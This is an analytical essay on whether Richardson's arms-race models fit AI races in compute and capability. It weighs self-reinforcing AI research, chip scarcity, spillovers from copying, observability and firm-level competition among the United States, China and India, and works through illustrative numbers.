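Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable one another's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Nobody seems to have published a formal model of it, for two states or more. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends mainly on each side's ability to see what the others are building and to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns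 that AI projects might become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

A standard game suggests that having more states able to punish a violation could make punishment less certain, unless they agreed in advance who would do it. Suppose that state A starts a forbidden project, that each other state would lose 1 if it succeeded, and that a state that stopped it would lose 0.3 through retaliation. If B is the only other state, it acts. If C could also act, B and C would each prefer that the other did. In the equilibrium where B and C use the same strategy, each holds back with probability 0.3, so there is a 9 per cent chance that neither acts.

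There are also no models in which three or more rival powers choose how much computing power to build over time. In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power between uses, but the total grows at a fixed rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on verifying restraint, also assumes fixed growth, with computing power doubling every six months whatever anyone does. Neither model can therefore represent one power building more data centres in response to another's.

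The AI model closest to Richardson's equations comes from finance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes attackers and defenders who build up capability against each other, and cites Richardson as a forerunner. Its model has two sides and does not solve for how they would adjust their strategies as the contest unfolds. A model of a chain of rivals needs at least three competitors and separate reaction coefficients for each pair, and no published AI model appears to have both.

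## Which features carry over to races in compute and AI capability

Without a model of this kind, we can judge whether Richardson's results apply to AI by checking his assumptions one at a time. Either compute or capability could take the place of arms, and an assumption may hold for only one of them. Compute is the stock of computing power that a country or company can use. It consists of chips, which someone has to make, buy, house and power. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work. Capability is what the AI systems can do. It depends on compute, but a discovery can raise it suddenly and a rival can copy it.

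Neither compute nor AI capability looks close to equilibrium. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. But capability would keep rising through ordinary technical progress even if nobody were racing. Growth therefore does not prove that there is an arms race in AI, and the models are most useful for asking how much the rivals' reactions add to that growth.

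### What slows a buildup

Fatigue has fairly clear counterparts in compute. One is ageing. If a fifth of a country's chips need replacing every year, that alone adds 0.2 to its fatigue coefficient. Another is electricity. A June 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment describes tightening limits on American construction from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. China faces looser limits, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its vast expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap.

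The third is money. The Chinese broker CSC Financial calculated that four large American firms raised their cash capital spending by 108 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by about 10 per cent. Three of the four spent more than their operations brought in, as reported in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动* (2026). *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), published by Second Order by TKN, reports that Meta is selling $35 billion of stock.

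Revenue works in the opposite direction. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. The companies spend part of that revenue on more compute, which earns them more revenue. Similarly, AI that speeds up AI research helps produce more capable AI, which can speed up research further.

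Both effects add a term sx to a state's growth, where s is the strength of self-reinforcement. Adding this to the fatigue term −αx gives −(α − s)x, so self-reinforcement acts as negative fatigue, and the linear results still hold with α − s in place of α.

Suppose three identical mutual rivals have fatigue coefficients of 1, defence coefficients of 0.4 and grievance terms of 10. A surplus shared by all three changes at the rate 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the triangle is stable and each state settles at 50 units. Self-reinforcement of 0.1 lowers net fatigue to 0.9 and doubles that level to 100. At 0.2, there is no resting point. At 0.4, net fatigue is 0.6 and the shared surplus grows at 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, doubling every three and a half years, although no state reacts more strongly to its rivals than before. Any two of these states would still be stable without the third.

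If only one of the three states has self-reinforcement, the triangle stays stable until s reaches about 0.47. If s exceeds 1, that state's buildup grows without limit even without rivals. High fatigue in the other two then cannot stabilize the race, because a stable race requires every state to have some fatigue.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence on self-reinforcement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026 its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively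 attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

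By contrast, Google's October 2026 safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development. It did find that AI was automating some components of the work, with humans still involved.

The two reports could both be right. AI can do a large share of the work behind today's gains without making gains arrive faster than before, if the remaining problems are harder. Anthropic may also be ahead of Google in automating research. METR's study deserves more weight on whether acceleration is possible at all, because outsiders looked for it in a company's internal data, but it covers only one company and cannot show what is happening at the others. If the companies do differ, the triangle with one self-reinforcing rival is the closer model, and its limit is 0.47 instead of 0.2.

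In AI capability, the closest equivalent to fatigue is diminishing returns, which seem to be strong. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' work must speed up for progress to double its pace. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by improvements in method. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries then run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the required speed-up is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put theirs at about 12.

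Faster coding alone could not achieve this. If half of the work is not coding and does not speed up, output can at most double, as a commenter noted in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa.

METR's headline figure also does not give a value for s, the self-reinforcement term in Richardson's equations. The figure compares two speeds, whereas s measures how much a higher level of capability adds to the speed. Let x be a company's score on a capability index, and ignore its rivals. If the pace rose once and has since stayed at twice its old value, self-reinforcement now just balances fatigue. If the pace instead doubles every year, self-reinforcement exceeds fatigue by ln 2, or about 0.69 a year, and the company's capability grows without limit even without a race. An average over one year is consistent with both accounts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration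 over the next year, which makes compounding more plausible but does not show it.

### Customers or rivals

Two rivals are linked only if one builds because the other has built. At first sight, the investment plans of the four American firms look like a chain of such reactions. Between January and July 2026, Amazon raised its plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, Google from about $180 billion to $200 billion, Meta from about $125 billion to $138 billion, and Microsoft from an estimated $140 billion to $175 billion.

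But all four could also be responding to demand from the same customers. Amazon's cloud business says it is sold out into 2028, and Chittum (2026) also found strong demand behind the October results in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Such demand belongs in the grievance term, which raises the level of compute but does not affect stability. If it explained the whole buildup, every reaction ratio would be zero, and we would learn nothing about AI from the thresholds for pairs and triangles.

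To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an event that changes one firm's compute without changing demand for everyone's, as rainfall changed how much individual groups fought in the Congo. Construction delays might do this. In October, for example, Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Rivals should slow down a little if they are reacting to Microsoft's compute, but speed up if they take over its waiting customers. Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. One quarter is far too little evidence for a conclusion, but a few years of such delays would provide a usable test.

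Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows too. This policy position implies a positive link from China's pace to that of the United States, although nobody knows how large the link is or how far the US government shares the position.

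China may be reacting to the United States in ways that a reaction ratio of Chinese chips per American chip would miss. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities, which lead developers to compete differently from the Americans. Spending alone would suggest a weak response. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He also describes Chinese laboratories as short of both chips and capital, so the spending gap reflects their limited means more than their intentions.

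### Knowledge that spreads without hostility

One laboratory's progress in AI often raises everyone's capability, whereas one country's tanks do not equip its neighbour's army. Researchers publish methods, some companies release open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and developers train their own models on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three American sources of Chinese progress: smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models. The smuggled and rented chips supply compute, so only the model outputs are a leak of capability.

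The flow can also help the follower find users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread on.

A spillover looks the same as a positive link in a matrix of coefficients, and it can push a system towards instability in the same way. But fear doesn't cause it, so reassurance and treaties of friendship would not change it, while secrecy would reduce it. It also depends on the gap between leader and follower, because a rival can only copy from someone who is ahead.

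Suppose the leader's capability rises by 10 points a year, the follower's own work adds 6, and copying closes the gap at a rate of m = 1 per year. The gap settles at (10 − 6)/1 = 4 points, or about five months of the leader's progress. If new restrictions halve the rate of copying, the gap widens over several years to 8 points, or nearly ten months. If the leader's pace doubles instead, and the follower's own work stays the same, the gap reaches 14 points, or more than eight months at the new pace.

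The real lag is about this size. Chan put it at several months or more. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six, after moves in November 2026 to block all three routes at once. But the lag alone is not enough to tell how much of China's progress comes from copying. A follower whose own work adds 8 points a year and who copies at half the rate would also settle 4 points behind.

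The direction of the flow is also disputed. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, prompted a debate about what Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, calls freeriding. But anyone in the United States or a third country can also download an open Chinese model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. Third countries would lose the most if access ended, since they have fewer strong models of their own.

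### Scarce chips and capped responses

In Richardson's equations, a state can always buy the arms that fear of its rivals leads it to want. AI chips come from a few manufacturers with limited output, so when one buyer gets more, others may get less. Suppose the manufacturers make 100 units of compute a year and divide them among three buyers, A, B and C, in proportion to their offers, as in a simple contest model. If the offers are equal, each buyer gets about 33 units. If A doubles its offer, it gets 50 and the others get 25 each. If B and C then double theirs, each buyer gets about 33 again but pays twice as much as at first.

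When the supply of chips is fixed, fear among the buyers raises the price but not the number of chips made. If factories make 100 units a year and a fifth of all chips wear out each year, the total stock cannot pass 500 units, however frightened the buyers are. Over a longer period, high prices fund new factories and the limit rises, but only as fast as the factories can be built.

Scarcity can also make a link negative. If, for each unit A holds, B adds k units out of fear and loses c units because A has bought them, the link from A to B is k − c, which is negative when c exceeds k. Once c exceeds k + α for both buyers, even a small lead grows until one buyer has nearly all the chips. The matrix test for many states assumes that no link is negative, so it does not cover buyers who compete for the same supply.

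American and Chinese buyers draw on partly separate supplies of AI chips, and China's is much smaller. Huawei, China's leading designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Each of Huawei's newest chips has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. American export controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

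Epoch AI, the research group that published that estimate, also examined the effect of such a limit at one site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

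Because China is short of chips, even a strong wish to match American compute could produce only a weak response for some years. Like a budget ceiling, this limit would also reduce the effect on states further along a chain. If India built compute in response to China, for example, China's chip shortage would keep much of an American buildup from affecting India.

The ceiling is less firm than the two data centres suggest, because Chinese firms have many sites and have also rented chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An American rule of November 2026 closed this route.

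Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States firmly blocks rented and smuggled chips and withdraws export licences, it will have 12 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 if it grows fast. China's compute ceiling therefore depends partly on a rival's decisions and partly on its own chip production.

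Denying chips to a rival is a way of racing that Richardson left out. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a descriptive model of national AI capacity, includes it on the grounds that a competitor in an arms race may have a reason to keep the other nation from improving its position. Anthropic urges the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Opponents of tighter controls reply that such controls would only speed up China's effort to become self-reliant. In the equations, controls impose a low ceiling now and may raise the grievance term, so whether they reduce Chinese compute over ten years depends on which effect is larger. Rhodium Group's range from 5 to 17 shows how uncertain the outcome is.

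The United States supplies most other countries with advanced compute. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) calls it the world's supplier and wants it to export to everyone except China. A third power's stock of compute therefore depends on American permission as well as on its own fears.

### Who is within range

A model trained in a data centre matters equally to every rival, wherever they are, whereas a missile threatens only the countries within its range. Compute is therefore more like an arsenal that counts in full against every rival than like troops on one border, so a third rival should increase the effort against the first two rather than divert it.

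Distance also cannot keep two powers from being linked in an AI race. Southern Asia has chains of rivals partly because some states are out of reach of others or have no quarrel with them. In AI, only the second reason applies, so the natural pattern is for every serious competitor to watch every other, and this is the pattern most likely to escalate without limit. Governments may still ignore competitors that are far behind, as China has mostly ignored India's nuclear weapons.

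Once a conflict starts, a state facing two cyberattacks at once has to divide its compute between them, because chips that are busy with one task cannot do another. It does not have to divide its capability, because it can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it has.

### What rivals can see, and how soon

Compute is hard to hide. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Horinger, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Coloured blurs in one image indicated that cooling fans were turning. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside.

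Their central estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents is still uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That range is wide enough to affect whether a race near the threshold is stable. Three mutual rivals with true reaction ratios of 0.4 are stable, because the limit is 0.5. If each plans for the top of a range like this one, it reacts to 1.74 times the likely amount, which raises the effective ratio to 0.70. If each plans for the bottom, the ratio falls to 0.18. Cautious planners could therefore start a runaway race even when their estimates from satellite images are quite accurate on average.

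Capability is much harder to observe, partly because companies use models internally before releasing them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even public models are becoming harder to measure.

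Access does not remove all doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, months before the review appeared. The company said its redactions withheld information that could accelerate other developers. Trying to prevent such spillovers thus makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. A state that underestimates a rival's hidden capability reacts too little, and may then react abruptly when the rival reveals it. Smooth linear equations do not capture such abrupt changes.

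Rivals take years to respond in compute, but they can copy a capability in months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes by default that investment turns into computing stock on a timescale of two years, and that costs rise steeply if investors hurry. Cottier and Bye assume four months between the sale of a chip and its first use, so most of the delay comes earlier, from building the site and waiting for chips.

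The triangle with links of 0.4 is stable only if reaction and restraint are both delayed by less than about 1.12 years. If planners looked only at the data centres already running and had to wait two years for each order, stocks would therefore swing ever more widely between glut and shortage. Firms that publish plans a year ahead and count the chips they have ordered should avoid the worst of these swings.

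### Firms inside states

Richardson treated each alliance as one nation. A model that treats the United States and China as single competitors simplifies in a similar way, because compute belongs mostly to companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese company DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent.

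How a country divides its compute matters because a leading model comes from one project, and a country can enlarge its biggest project without buying more chips. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project, China has 15 per cent of the world's compute and gathers two thirds of it into a single national effort. That project would match or exceed OpenAI's share, but a rival that counts national stocks would see no buildup because China's total would be unchanged.

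Competition inside a country can also drive up its total compute. If four American firms are mutual rivals with reaction ratios above one third, American compute keeps growing until money or supply stops it, whatever China does. China would see a national buildup and might reasonably think it was the target. A treaty between the two governments could remove the link between them without affecting the race among the firms.

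The table sets the main assumptions against the evidence.

| Assumption | Compute | Capability | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's own level slows its growth | Partly: ageing, power and cost, offset by revenue | Doubtful: harder problems, offset by AI research | Whether any resting point exists |
| States build because rivals do | Unproven, since customers explain much | Stated as a motive, size unknown | Thresholds for pairs and triangles |
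| No link is negative | Fails where buyers share a supplier | Mostly holds, and copying adds positive links | The matrix test |
| A state can always respond | Fails, above all for China | Mostly holds, through copying | Runaway growth and spread along a chain |
| One stock counts against every rival | Holds in peacetime | Holds | A third rival raises effort |
| Rivals know each other's levels | To within a factor of about two | Poorly | Effective reaction ratios |
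| Responses are immediate | Fails: years | Fails: months | Absence of swings |
| Each state acts as one | Fails | Fails | The number of rivals to count |

### Three powers worked through

The following case combines several of these features for the United States, China and India, and all its numbers are assumed. China eventually adds 0.3 units of compute for each unit the United States adds, and the United States adds 0.5 for each Chinese unit. India adds 0.2 for each Chinese unit, but it buys from American suppliers, so it loses 0.1 for each unit American buyers take. Neither the United States nor China reacts to India. One unit of compute yields one unit of capability, and for each unit of capability the United States gains, the other two gain half a unit by copying.

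The United States now decides, for reasons of its own, to add 10 units of compute. Each cell below gives the final change in compute, then the final change in capability.

| Case | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three can respond | 11.8 / 11.8 | 3.5 / 9.4 | −0.5 / 5.4 |
| China cannot get more chips | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 5.0 | −1.0 / 4.0 |
| The same, and nobody can copy | 10.0 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | −1.0 / −1.0 |
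| China cannot get more chips, and American capability reinforces itself by 0.4 | 10.0 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 8.3 | −1.0 / 7.3 |

In the first row the buildup shrinks to about a third when it reaches China, and in India the shortage of chips outweighs the fear of China. Chip counts would show strong damping, but capability has risen in all three countries, almost as much in China as in the United States.

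These figures assume that governments react to compute, which they can count. The United States might instead react to Chinese capability, with the same ratio of 0.5, while China still cannot get more chips. American progress would then leak to China, and the United States would respond to the rise in Chinese capability by adding more compute. It would end with 13.3 extra units of compute instead of 10, or 17.1 with self-reinforcement of 0.4. If self-reinforcement reached 0.75, this loop would make American compute grow without limit, even though China had not installed a single extra chip. The loop would end if the leak stopped or if the American government judged the leaked capability harmless.

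Nobody appears to have measured the numbers this comparison depends on. There are no published estimates of how much compute the United States or China adds because of the other, or of how India or a Gulf state responds to either. The strength of copying is unknown, since a lag of a few months fits many combinations of copying and independent work. The amount of compute that one buyer's orders take from another is also unknown. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 bounds the estimated speed of progress at one company, but not the self-reinforcement behind it. The ceiling on China's compute supply is the best-measured feature, and it may change with a new export rule or Chinese factory.
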